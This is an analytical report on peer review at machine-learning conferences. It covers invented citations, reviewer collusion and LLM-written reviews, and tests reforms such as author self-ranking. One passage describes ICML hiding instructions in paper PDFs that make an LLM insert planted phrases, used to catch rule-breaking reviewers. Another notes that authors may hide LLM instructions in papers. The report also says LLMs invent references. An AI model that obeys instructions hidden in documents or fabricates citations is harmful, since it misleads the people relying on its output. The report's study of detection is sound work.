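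Conference reviewers have recently missed a much simpler kind of error, the references to nonexistent work that LLMs sometimes invent and some authors leave in. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, checked all the papers published in 2024 and 2025 at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language processing, and at their workshops. Nearly 300 papers had at least one invented reference. Most were from 2025, and half were from EMNLP 2025 alone. More than 100 of those EMNLP papers were in the main program or in Findings, a companion publication for other accepted papers.

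*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports smaller numbers in computing education research, where manual checks confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers. At SIGCSE TS, one of the field's conferences, the count rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Some of these references are easy to overlook. One gave a real paper's title and venue but listed the wrong authors, all well-known researchers in the field.

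The cases of invented references suggest that many reviewers don't check whether a cited work exists, let alone whether it supports the claim, even though looking one up takes only a minute. However, authors can add references to the final version after review. An invented reference is also less serious than a false proof, and it may not affect a paper's results.

### Matching reviewers with papers

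The quality of a review depends a lot on who gets the paper, because a reviewer who knows the subject is more likely to notice mistakes. To assign papers, conferences usually combine reviewers' bids with a similarity score, which software calculates by comparing the text of a submission with the reviewer's past papers. In 2020, ICML asked reviewers to bid on at least 30 to 40 of about 5,000 submissions. An algorithm then searched for good matches, with three reviewers per paper and at most six papers per reviewer, and area chairs could correct the assignments.

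Maximising the total quality of the matches can be unfair to some papers. Suppose Ana's match scores are 0.9 for paper 1 and 0.5 for paper 2, while Ben's are 0.4 and 0.1. The total is highest, at 1.0, when Ana reviews paper 1 and Ben reviews paper 2, which he hardly understands. Swapping them lowers the total to 0.9 but gives both papers a tolerable reviewer. ICML therefore used a method that also tries to balance the quality of matches across papers.

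Assignment methods can only choose from the reviewers a conference has, and when submissions grow faster than the supply of experienced reviewers, organisers relax their requirements. In 2016, NeurIPS found 36% of its reviewers by asking each submission's authors to nominate someone, and 70% of those recruits were doctoral students. The assignment software may also have little information about the reviewers. In 2020, ICML had no similarity scores for 706 of its 3,012 regular reviewers, so it had to match them using their bids and stated topics.

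There is little evidence so far that wider recruitment has done much harm. An analysis of NeurIPS 2016 found that reviewers nominated by authors gave similar scores to reviewers chosen by the organisers, but were slightly harsher about clarity. At ICML 2020, area chairs gave volunteers an average rating of 2.02 and invited reviewers 2.11. But those volunteers had at least two papers at leading conferences and had reviewed before, so their ratings are weak evidence of what happens when a conference needs to find tens of thousands of reviewers in one year.

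Assignment also relies on honest bidding. If ICML had assigned papers at random, a reviewer with six papers would have had about a 1-in-800 chance of getting any particular one. A strong bid makes that much more likely, which helps experts get papers they know well but also helps dishonest reviewers get the papers they want. Goldberg and colleagues describe collusion rings, in which researchers try to get assigned one another's papers and then praise them. A reviewer acting alone can also mark down other people's papers to help their own.

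Organisers can look for suspicious patterns, such as reviewers who bid on papers far outside their field or who keep reviewing each other favourably. These patterns are only clues, because people in a small specialty often review one another honestly. NeurIPS acknowledges a small number of deceptive bidders, and ICLR found signs of collusion after the 2025 leak. Such cases can't reliably show how common collusion is, because successful collusion looks like ordinary enthusiasm for a paper.

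### Would diligent experts agree?

Careless reviewing surely adds to the disagreement between committees, but it would have to be extremely common to explain all of it. Suppose that a share *c* of reviews are worthless, with scores unrelated to the paper, and that the scores of any two serious reviews have a correlation *s*. Two reviews are both serious with probability (1 − *c*)², so if both kinds of review have the same average and spread of scores, the correlation over all pairs is

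*r* = (1 − *c*)² *s*.

At NeurIPS, *r* is about 0.3. If serious reviewers agreed perfectly, so that *s* was 1, about 45% of all reviews would have to be worthless to produce that figure. If 20% were worthless, *s* would be 0.47. Replacing those reviews with serious ones would lower the flip rate from about 50% to about 40%, given three reviews per paper and an acceptance rate of 23%. Doubling the number of reviewers would bring a similar improvement, but most of the disagreement would remain.

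There is no good estimate of the share of worthless reviews. Area chairs at ICML 2020 rated more reviews above their expectations than below them, but Goldberg and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely heavily on such ratings.

Other evidence suggests that experts would often disagree. At ICLR 2025, reviewers who said they were confident agreed only slightly more than the rest, and even co-authors at NeurIPS 2021 often disagreed about which of their own papers was better.

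The planted errors are the best evidence on the other side, because they show that reviewers often overlook serious problems. But if this were the main cause of disagreement, the organisers of the two NeurIPS reruns should have found many fatal flaws that only one committee had noticed, and they found very few. Overlooking smaller mistakes may have caused disagreement more often.

More diligence could make reviewers disagree more about some papers. If three reviewers skim a paper and like it, they will give it similar scores, but if one of them checks the proof and finds a gap, that reviewer will give it a lower score than the other two.

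## Reviews written with language models

Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, reviewers short of time have been able to get a plausible review from an LLM within minutes. If many reviewers use the same few models, two committees may agree more often without judging papers any better.

### How far the practice has spread

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, studied reviews for ICLR, NeurIPS, EMNLP and CoRL, a conference on robot learning. They estimated that LLMs had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews written after ChatGPT's release. They found no such change in reviews for the Nature family of journals.

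The method estimates the share of LLM-written sentences in a whole collection of reviews without classifying any single review. Suppose a word appears in 1% of sentences by human reviewers and 11% of sentences by an LLM. If it appears in 2% of the sentences in a new batch of reviews, about a tenth of those sentences probably came from an LLM, since 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%. The real calculation combines many words.

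In late 2025, Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University suspected that LLMs had written some of the reviews of a submission to ICLR 2026 and asked for help on social media (Plagiarism Today, *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review*, 2025, citing a Nature report by Miryam Naddaf). In response, Pangram, a company that sells detection software, scanned all of the conference's roughly 75,800 reviews and classified 21% as entirely AI-generated. More than half showed some sign of AI use, according to Slashdot's summary of the same report. These figures are shares of reviews, whereas Liang and colleagues measured a share of text, so comparing them does not give an exact growth rate.

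### What a detector can show

A detector is much better at estimating the share of reviews written with language models than at identifying which reviews those are. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the roughly 60,000 human-written reviews at ICLR 2026, it would produce about 600 false accusations but raise the estimated share by less than one percentage point.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews. The detectors often labelled reviews as LLM-written when a person had written them and an LLM had only polished them. Detectors also cannot show where a review's opinions came from. A reviewer who reads a paper closely and asks an LLM to turn their notes into paragraphs may produce the same kind of prose as one who never opened the paper.

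ICLR's 2026 rules allowed reviewers to use LLMs if they disclosed it, and held them responsible for any false claims or invented references. The organisers ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely LLM-generated. According to ICLR's retrospective, the organisers called the accuracy of such detectors "far from perfect", so they asked area chairs to treat a flag as one sign of a possibly poor review rather than as an offence.

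*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML 2026 detected reviews written with LLMs. The organisers hid instructions in each paper's PDF that told an LLM to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer had less than a one-in-ten-billion chance of using a given pair by accident. This method caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use LLMs. ICML rejected 497 papers because a reviewer their authors had to supply was among those caught.

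Finding the planted phrases in a review is nearly conclusive evidence that an LLM wrote it. Their absence is only weak evidence that one didn't, because the trap works only if the reviewer gives the LLM the PDF and copies its answer without removing the phrases, and news of the trap spread early in the review period.

### The randomized experiment at ICML 2026

ICML had two rules for reviewers that year. One banned LLMs completely. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and related work and to polish their own writing, but not to find strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions or draft the review.

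Authors could require the ban, and did so for 7,041 of the 23,918 main-track papers. The organisers randomly assigned 10% of the other 16,877 to the ban as well. Kim and colleagues compared these 1,686 papers with the 15,191 left under the permissive rule.

| | Ban | Limited use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
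| Average length of a review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Area chairs' average rating of the reviews, standardized | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Only the last two differences were more than negligible. Kim and colleagues estimated the increase in length at 5.5–7% across their analyses. The higher ratings may be partly due to length, since the gap in ratings halved when they adjusted for it, and the NeurIPS padding trial had already shown that people rate longer reviews more highly.

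They also randomly assigned reviewers who were willing to accept either rule and whose papers all allowed LLM use, placing 1,008 under a ban on LLM use and 912 under the permissive rule. On the 940 papers with at least one reviewer from each group, the groups' average scores differed by only 0.002 points. The permissive group's reviews were 199 characters longer, but area chairs rated them no better.

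### How much non-compliance hides

The experiment compared a ban on LLM use with a more permissive rule, and many reviewers under each broke it. In an anonymous survey after the review process, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used an LLM. Under the permissive rule, 36.5% admitted at least one forbidden use, such as asking an LLM for feedback ideas (24.2%) or having it draft part of the review (16.2%). Reviewers who broke the rules often blamed their workload or said they were unsure what was allowed.

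Estimates of LLM use under the ban vary enormously with the method:

| Measure | Ban | Limited use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing the hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Surveyed reviewers who reported using an LLM | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Randomized reviewers' reviews that Pangram's software did not classify as human-written | 52% | 65% |

The survey probably understates violations. It reached a small fraction of reviewers, over-represented winners of reviewing awards, and excluded the people the trap had caught. Pangram's software may overstate violations because it makes mistakes.

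If reviewers in the two groups use LLMs at similar rates, the groups' scores will differ little even if LLMs have a large effect on scores. Pangram classified 59% of reviews as human-written for papers that ICML had moved to the ban, and 37% for papers under the permissive rule. If the rule changed LLM use in only 22% of reviews, the effect of that use is the score difference between the groups divided by 0.22. The data are compatible with scores up to about 0.05 points higher under the permissive rule, so LLM use could have raised a score by nearly a quarter of a point without the experiment detecting it.

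The comparison also provides no information about reviewers who would use an LLM under either rule, because both groups contain them. These reviewers may well delegate the most. The result is good evidence that allowing limited help instead of banning it made little difference to decisions at one conference, but weak evidence about reviews that an LLM writes entirely.

Reviewers' own impressions were more favorable than the ratings. Of those who had used an LLM, 76% thought it had improved their reviews, and the same share said it had saved them time. Nearly half of the area chairs who answered had also used one, often to combine the reviewers' opinions. ICML had given area chairs no specific guidance on using LLMs.

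### LLM feedback for human reviewers

ICLR tried a more limited role for LLMs in 2025. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) built a system of five LLMs that suggested improvements to submitted reviews. It flagged rude remarks and criticisms that needed to be more specific, and pointed to passages that might answer reviewers' questions. It did not propose new criticisms, and reviewers could ignore its suggestions.

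The organisers randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews for feedback, and 18,946 received it. Reviewers revised 26.6% of those reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases. But Thakkar and colleagues had chosen these cases from reviews that incorporated most of the suggestions. Revised reviews were also about 80 words longer on average, which may have contributed to the preference.

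One exchange shows a weakness of the system. A reviewer asked how the method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed out that the paper already had results for Llama 2, so the reviewer asked for Llama 3 instead. The new question was more specific, but it gave the authors more work and maintained an objection that the paper had largely answered.

Authors wrote replies about 6% longer when the system had selected the review for feedback. Average scores did not change significantly. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Clearer reviews may help authors, but this trial provides no evidence that they make committees agree.

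### Official AI reviews

For its 2026 conference, AAAI gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review in addition to at least two human ones (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026). The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations. The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for earlier work, and it criticised its own draft before producing the final version. All the AI reviews were generated in less than a day, at a cost of under a dollar per paper.

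In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, the AI reviews led by 0.67 points on identifying technical errors and by 0.61 on raising points the respondent had not considered. But respondents found the AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. In written comments, the most common complaint was poor judgment of a paper's novelty and importance.

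The preference was strongest among authors. At NeurIPS, authors had rated favourable reviews far above unfavourable ones, so the AI reviews, which gave no verdict, may have had an unfair advantage with them. Among committee members, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. Every paper got an AI review, so the pilot had no control group for testing whether these reviews changed decisions.

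Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 errors in accepted papers, one at a time. The full system caught 64% of them, while a single prompt to the same kind of model caught 43%. In the medical journal experiments, human reviewers caught between a quarter and a third of the errors, but each paper had many errors, so the figures are not directly comparable.

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better on every measure they could construct than reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had considered unusually good. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that an AI judge and former journal editors mostly preferred the AI reviews without knowing which they were. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, calls King and Worthington's methodology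 flawed. King and Worthington cite two other journal comparisons with conflicting results. Human reviews of 119 articles in BMJ Open raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's, while two editors at a cardiology journal rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher than human ones on five of seven criteria.

NeurIPS designed its 2026 experiment to observe how reviewers use an LLM. Each paper that a volunteer reviews is randomly assigned to one of three conditions: no assistance, an LLM with minimal guidance, or an LLM with more structured guidance. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing the condition. NeurIPS also logs all exchanges between reviewers and the LLM, which ICML could learn about only by asking people. The logs will not show whether reviewers in the unassisted condition used a chatbot separately.

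### Would LLM reviewers make reruns more consistent?

An LLM can give the same paper different scores on different runs because it generates text partly at random. In October 2026, Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland had LLMs review 200 ICLR papers ten times each. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports that the most consistent model gave the same score in all ten reviews for only 56.5% of the papers.

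Giving a paper the same score ten times is a demanding test, though Voss treats failing it as serious. If a model returned a paper's usual score 94% of the time, all ten runs would match for only about 55% of papers. Depending on the model, scores for 91.5% to 100% of papers stayed within one point across all the runs. *Style over Substance?* (2026) found a typical spread of about 0.5 points for several models, though 1.24 for one. At ICLR 2025, the scores that different human reviewers gave the same paper had a spread of about 1.4.

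Switching to a different model changes the ratings much more than running the same model again. For *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty recent models review submissions to ICLR 2027 while the conference was still reviewing them. On 183 randomly drawn papers, the share rated 3 or 4 out of 4 fell by 52 percentage points between an earlier and a later version of Anthropic's Claude Opus. On 60 papers, it fell by 53 points between two versions of Google's Gemini. Telling the models to rate only the top 30% of papers that highly did not remove the difference. On the papers where Guo tried this, the earlier Opus still gave a 3 or 4 to 92% and the later one to 12%.

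The later version of Opus was harsher partly because it listed more weaknesses. After Guo rewrote the critiques in a neutral format, those from the later version listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for the earlier version. Another model judged that the paper's text supported most of the weaknesses listed by each version.

A conference could avoid the shift in harshness by ranking papers instead of using a fixed cutoff. Guo also asked each model for a paper's percentile among all submissions. The next table converts the correlations between such rankings into flip rates, assuming bell curves and an acceptance rate of 30%.

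| Rerun | Correlation | Estimated flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same version of Opus, run twice | 0.87–0.94 | 16–24% |
| Opus 4.6, then Opus 5.5 | 0.73 | 35% |
| Two human committees at NeurIPS 2021 | 0.59 | 43% |

These figures somewhat overstate the LLMs' consistency, because Guo sampled papers across the range of human scores, while NeurIPS duplicated a random sample. Even so, one model run twice would probably be more consistent than two human committees. *APRES* (2026) also simulated a rerun with LLM reviewers that accepted the top quarter of papers, and found less disagreement between models from the same company.

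Committees that used different models could disagree much more. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) asked four LLMs to review 200 articles that leading journals had already published. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another did so for all of them.

### Agreement through shared errors

A reviewer can be perfectly consistent by giving every paper the same score. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol nearly did this in Guo's test, rating 23 of 24 submissions a 2. In a set of 20 papers that had won awards at major conferences and that the model did not recognize, it gave 16 a 1 or 2.

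A subtler danger is that LLM reviewers make the same mistakes as each other. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.49 between AI reviewers' scores, but only 0.15 between AI and human scores. Shared errors can make LLMs agree more with each other than with humans. The variation in a score can be divided into the paper's quality, errors that all reviewers of one kind share, and errors peculiar to one review. For example, the shares might be 20%, 29% and 51% for an LLM, and 30%, 0% and 70% for a human. These shares are invented, but chosen to give correlations of 0.49 between LLMs and 0.30 between humans.

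| Reviews averaged | Agreement between LLM committees | LLM committee's correlation with quality | Agreement between human committees | Human committee's correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

In this example, the LLM committees always agree more than the human committees and are always less accurate. Averaging more reviews does not remove the errors they share, so the LLM committee's correlation with quality can never exceed 0.64. The Spearman–Brown formula would not reveal this problem, because it is based on the assumption that all agreement reflects quality. The columns for human reviewers are too favourable, because human reviewers share prejudices too.

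LLM reviewers overlap in the errors they catch. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics papers and found correlations of 0.2 to 0.54 between the sets of errors that different systems caught. Two systems with the same instructions had a correlation of 0.48. If each caught half of the errors, 37% would go unnoticed by both, compared with 25% if their results were uncorrelated.

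AI reviews also overlap more in wording than human reviews do. Baumann and colleagues measured how similar reviews of the same paper were, on a scale where 1 means identical in content and language. The average was 0.88 for AI reviews and 0.81 for human ones. One model used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in reviews of fewer than 1% of papers.

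The low correlation between AI and human scores is weaker evidence against AI reviews than it seems, because two human reviewers at ICLR 2026 had a first-round correlation of only 0.20. Baumann and colleagues also found that human scores predicted ICLR's decisions better than scores from AI-generated reviews. A randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average human score than a randomly chosen rejected one 82% of the time, and a higher AI score 71% of the time. Two things could partly explain this gap. Most papers had more human reviews to average, and area chairs may have discounted reviews that detectors flagged.

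Newer models may do better. Guo tested whether a model's ranking predicted the average of two human reviewers' scores better than a third human reviewer did. On 99 papers, Claude Opus 5.5 had a correlation of 0.44 with that average, and the third human had 0.23. On 119 papers, two OpenAI models had correlations of 0.31 and 0.32, and the third human had 0.14. The gaps are large but uncertain, since their 95% intervals just include zero. A model could also predict scores well by learning reviewers' prejudices along with their standards, so a higher correlation doesn't prove that its judgments are better. Guo has registered further tests against ICLR's decisions on December 16.

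### Rewriting, prestige and LLM-written papers

Shared errors are also easier to exploit, because an author who expects an LLM to review a paper can test drafts on one first. Authors who don't know which three people will review their paper have to write for a range of tastes.

Baumann and colleagues gave an LLM each paper's source files and AI review, and had it rewrite the paper with no human oversight or new research. AI reviewers scored the rewritten papers 0.45 points higher on average, and the papers became more alike. Conferences forbid authors from hiding instructions to an LLM in a paper, but most let them use one to improve their writing, so this tactic doesn't necessarily break any rules.

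Prestige may influence LLMs too. King and Worthington cite studies suggesting that LLMs learn from human writing to favour authors by institution, seniority or fame. Removing the names should prevent this, but only if the model cannot identify the authors. Claude Opus 5.5, given only the titles of papers that ICLR had already decided on, named a first author in 27 cases and was right every time. An earlier version reported recognizing 11 decided papers and accepted all of them, when about 5 acceptances were expected. Models are less likely to recognize a new submission, but one with web access could find a preprint in seconds and, unlike a human reviewer, could do so in every review.

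LLMs might also favour papers that other LLMs helped to write. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, and at first found that LLM-assisted reviews seemed to favour LLM-assisted papers. If LLM-assisted reviews are lenient towards weak papers in general, and LLM-assisted papers are weaker on average, this pattern will appear even if writing style has no effect on the score.

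## Reforms that keep peer review

Conferences have changed how reviewers score papers, how much authors must review, and how reviews are turned into decisions. Very few of these reforms have been tested in randomized experiments on real submissions. One that was, ICLR's LLM feedback to reviewers in 2025, had no detectable effect on scores or acceptances.

| Reform | Problem it targets | Evidence so far |
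|---|---|---|
| Separate scores and contribution types | Reviewers value different things | In use, effect on decisions unknown |
| Correction for harsh or lenient reviewers | Reviewers use the scale differently | Real scores, almost no gain |
| Finer rating scales | Ties near the cutoff | Simulation |
| Authors' rankings of their own papers | Random error in scores | Real scores; in use at ICML 2026, no results yet |
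| More reviews per paper | Random error in scores | Simulation |
| Compulsory reviewing, submission limits, penalties | Workload and negligence | In use without a controlled test |
| Rewards for reviewers | Low effort | Experiments outside machine learning, mixed results |
| Higher acceptance rate | Reversals near the cutoff | Recount of real decisions at NeurIPS 2021 |
| Early rejection | Workload | In use at AAAI, error rates simulated |
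| Lottery among borderline papers | Choices that are close to random anyway | In use by research funders |
| Short summaries before full reviews | Random error and workload | Simulation |

### Separate scores and contribution types

NeurIPS reviewers rate quality, clarity, significance and originality separately, which can show whether two reviewers disagree about a paper or only about which qualities matter most. The ICLR 2027 chairs similarly distinguish correctness, which they call "mostly objective" though laborious to check, from significance, which they call "entirely subjective". If they are right, closer reading should settle disputes about correctness but may not settle disputes about significance.

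Separate ratings do not change decisions by themselves, because reviewers still choose how to weigh them in an overall score. A conference could impose a common rule for combining them. When Noothigattu and colleagues applied such a rule in their analysis, a fifth of the program changed, but nobody knows whether the change was an improvement. In 2013, AAAI told reviewers how to combine their ratings, but many ignored the instructions.

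In 2026 NeurIPS changed the standard that reviewers apply. Authors now label each paper as one of five contribution types: general, theory, use-inspired (for work on a real-world problem), concept and feasibility (for a risky idea with preliminary results), or negative results. Reviewers get guidelines on what the four review criteria mean for each type, so a theory paper should no longer lose marks for lacking large experiments. NeurIPS also reminds area chairs that new approaches can't be expected to beat the best existing results immediately.

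Most papers will probably be labelled general, as the organisers expect, so the change may affect few decisions. The organisers set a high bar for negative results and concept and feasibility papers. This discourages authors from using those labels to excuse unfinished work, but two committees may disagree about how high the bar is. There seem to be no published results yet on whether the types help committees agree.

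### Harsh reviewers and coarse scales

Correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers is easy, since it needs only the scores a conference already has, but it achieves little. At NeurIPS in 2014, it raised the correlation between committees by only 0.002. First-round ratings at ICLR also suggest that the correction would help little. If some reviewers were extremely harsh, many papers would have one review far below the rest. Arbuzov and colleagues found such a review on 5.2% of papers in 2025, close to the 5.1% their model predicted from random error alone.

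Another option is to have reviewers rank the papers they read, because a ranking is the same whether the reviewer is harsh or generous. *Rejoinder* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a reply to commentators on a study of authors' rankings, describes a method by Weichen Wang and Chengchun Shi that estimates quality from reviewers' rankings and works well even when reviewers' biases are large. But a reviewer with four weak papers still has to put one of them first, so the method relies on other reviewers' rankings to compare those papers with the rest. Neither approach makes research areas comparable. Xu and colleagues recommend that each area write down its own criteria, with corrections for individual reviewers as a supplement.

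A finer rating scale takes no extra reviewing time. In simulations with ICLR 2027's level of disagreement, a conference that accepted a quarter of its papers accepted 53% of the best quarter when it used the four-point scale and the actual number of reviews. With three reviews per paper on an infinitely fine scale, it accepted 57%. A coarse scale loses information when the reviewer picks a rating, and that information is hard to recover later. But the simulation assumes that reviewers have precise opinions to report, and real reviewers may not use the extra levels consistently.

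### Authors who rank their own papers

Authors know their papers well but would exaggerate if a conference asked them for scores. *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* (Su, 2021) proposed asking authors with several submissions to rank them instead. Its Isotonic Mechanism then adjusts the reviewers' average scores so that no paper scores lower than one its author ranked below it. It keeps the changes as small as possible by minimising the sum of their squares across the author's papers.

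For example, suppose an author ranks four papers in the order A, C, B, D:

| Author's rank | Paper | Reviewers' average | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | C | 4 | 5.5 |
| 3 | B | 7 | 5.5 |
| 4 | D | 3 | 3 |

The reviewers and the author disagree only about papers B and C, so each paper gets 5.5, the average of 7 and 4. The total stays at 22, so an author can raise one paper's score only by lowering another's.

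Su proved that honest ranking is an author's best strategy under three conditions. The author must know the true order of the papers, though an extension covers authors who are partly unsure. Reviewers' errors must follow the same pattern for all the author's papers. The author's total benefit must be the sum of the benefits from each paper, and these must be convex, meaning that each extra point of score is worth at least as much as the one before.

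The last condition matters because a false ranking tends to pull scores together, which hurts an author who gains most from very high scores. If two papers have true scores of 7 and 5 and reviewers make no errors, an honest ranking leaves the scores alone, while a reversed one turns both into 6. If a paper's value to its author is the square of its score, the honest ranking is worth 49 + 25 = 74 and the reversed one is worth 36 + 36 = 72. Su thinks the condition describes conferences reasonably well, because a top score can bring a talk instead of a poster.

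Many authors care more about how many papers get in. If the conference accepts every paper that scores at least 5.8, the dishonest author gets two papers accepted and the honest author gets only one. Several commentators, including Yoshua Bengio and Dinghuai Zhang, raised this problem. Authors might also favour a paper by a student who is looking for a job. Su and colleagues acknowledge these incentives and recommend starting with uses where little depends on the rankings.

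*The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested the mechanism on real scores. Just after the submission deadline, the researchers asked authors to rank their papers, telling them that the rankings would not affect decisions. They received 1,342 rankings covering 2,592 papers. They picked one review of each paper at random, adjusted its score using the rankings, and checked how well the adjusted score predicted the average score from the paper's other reviews. The adjustment lowered the mean squared error from 2.57 to between 1.97 and 2.07, a drop of 19% to 23%, depending on how they combined co-authors' rankings.

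The improvement would be smaller in practice, because conferences use the average of several reviews, which contains less error to begin with. Some of it also has nothing to do with what authors know. When a ranking contradicts the scores, the mechanism averages two noisy numbers, and this can reduce the error even if the author ranked the papers at random. For an author with two papers, random ranking would reduce the squared error by an expected

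(variance of a review's error − variance of quality) / 4.

The ICML data imply an error variance of about 1.7. If quality varied as much as at ICLR that year, with a variance of about 0.7, random rankings would lower the error by about 0.25. For authors with two papers, the error actually fell by 0.38, from 2.55 to 2.17. The comparison is rough, partly because some co-authors had ranked more papers, but it suggests that much of the gain came from averaging. Random rankings would be a fairer baseline than unadjusted scores for testing authors' rankings.

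Authors do have some idea which of their own papers are better, though. ICML accepted 38% of the papers that their authors ranked highest and 26% of those ranked lowest. Su and Su report in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the highest-ranked papers gained about twice as many citations over 16 months as the lowest-ranked, and included 17 of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations. Authors may have promoted their favourite papers more, but their rankings predicted citations better than reviewers' scores did.

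ICML cautiously began using the rankings in 2026. The conference measures the gap between each paper's original and adjusted scores and tells area chairs which papers have large gaps, so they can re-examine the reviews or recruit another reviewer. Area chairs are not told whether the authors thought the paper was better or worse than the reviewers did, so papers B and C in the example would look the same to them. Withholding the direction of the gap leaves less room for manipulation but discards much of the information.

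The mechanism helps prolific authors more, since a longer ranking provides more information. In the 2023 data, the error fell from 2.16 to 1.00 for the two authors who ranked 17 papers each. Splitting long lists by topic narrows this gap. Someone with a single paper benefits only if a co-author has submitted several, though 77% of ICML's 2023 papers had at least one such author. A randomized experiment at ICML 2026 is measuring the effect of ranking length, and Su and colleagues expected to report results later in the year.

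### What more reviews would cost

Collecting more reviews reduces random error, but the averaging formula implies that each additional review helps less than the last. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the first round of ICLR 2027 had taken 188 working years by early November, assuming three hours per review and 2,000 working hours a year. Giving each paper as many reviews as in 2026 would take about 33,000 more reviews, or another 50 working years. In their simulation, these extra reviews would raise the share of accepted papers that belonged in the top 32% from 58.5% to 60.8%.

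At that acceptance rate, the gain is about 300 better choices among roughly 13,000 accepted papers. Each would take about 330 hours of reviewing. That time might still be worthwhile if a wrong decision delays good research by months, but the same hours would improve more decisions if they went to papers near the cutoff instead of every paper. Giving extra reviews to the papers that ICML flags follows the same reasoning.

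Large increases in the number of reviews per paper are not feasible. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) simulated a conference based on the two NeurIPS reruns. A paper ranked between the top 3% and the top 10% by quality had a 74% chance of acceptance with three reviews and a 90% chance with eight. At eight reviews each, the 30,709 submissions to NeurIPS in 2026 would have needed almost 250,000 reviews.

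### Compulsory reviewing and submission limits

Some conferences require authors to supply the reviewers. ICLR required every 2026 submission to have an author who would review at least three papers, and anyone with three or more submissions had to review at least six. A paper that needs three reviews then supplies roughly as many as it uses. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) describes a similar rule at ICML, where authors with four or more papers had to review or help run the conference.

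These rules address the number of reviewers but not their skill or willingness. They are also hard to apply to papers by newcomers, because conferences want qualified reviewers and a fifth of ICLR's 2026 submissions had no author who qualified.

ICLR responded for 2027 by limiting each author to one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. It also limited everyone to 20 papers, partly to stop established researchers from lending their names to newcomers' papers on a large scale. If an author exceeds a limit, ICLR randomly chooses which of the papers to reject without review to bring the author back within it.

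The chairs had evidence that papers without a qualified reviewer were weaker on average. In 2026, ICLR rejected a quarter of them without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee. But only about 40% of these papers, or 8% of all submissions, shared an author with another paper in the group, and each of those authors could still have submitted one. The limit on newcomers would have removed well under 8% of submissions that year. The 20-paper limit would have affected fewer than 0.2% of authors.

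Simulations by Arbuzov and colleagues also suggest a small effect. The simulated newcomer limit blocked 3.6% of papers and did not improve selection. Authors who had just entered the field made up 29% of the simulated authors but led 76% of the blocked papers. However, the simulations assumed that newcomers were as able as everyone else and that nobody submitted low-effort papers, which conflicts with ICLR's own figures. The real limit therefore probably removes weaker papers than the simulated one did. The number of papers with ratings still more than doubled between 2026 and 2027, although it might have grown faster without the limits.

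A stricter limit would save more time. When each lead author in the simulation submitted only the two papers they thought best, reviewing hours fell by 24%, but about 6% of the papers in the top 3% never reached a reviewer. ICLR acknowledges that even its milder rules hurt some people, such as experienced researchers from other fields and junior researchers with a backlog of good papers. The rules also give qualified reviewers a reason to sell or trade authorship.

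### Penalties and rewards

When conferences require authors to review, they can punish careless reviewing by penalising the reviewer's own submissions. At NeurIPS in 2026, late reviewers can't see the reviews of their own papers until they finish, or until two days before the authors' reply period ends. Their co-authors lose access too. The organisers can also reject papers by reviewers or area chairs who are grossly negligent. In 2025, CVPR rejected 19 papers because their authors included reviewers whom area chairs had flagged as highly irresponsible.

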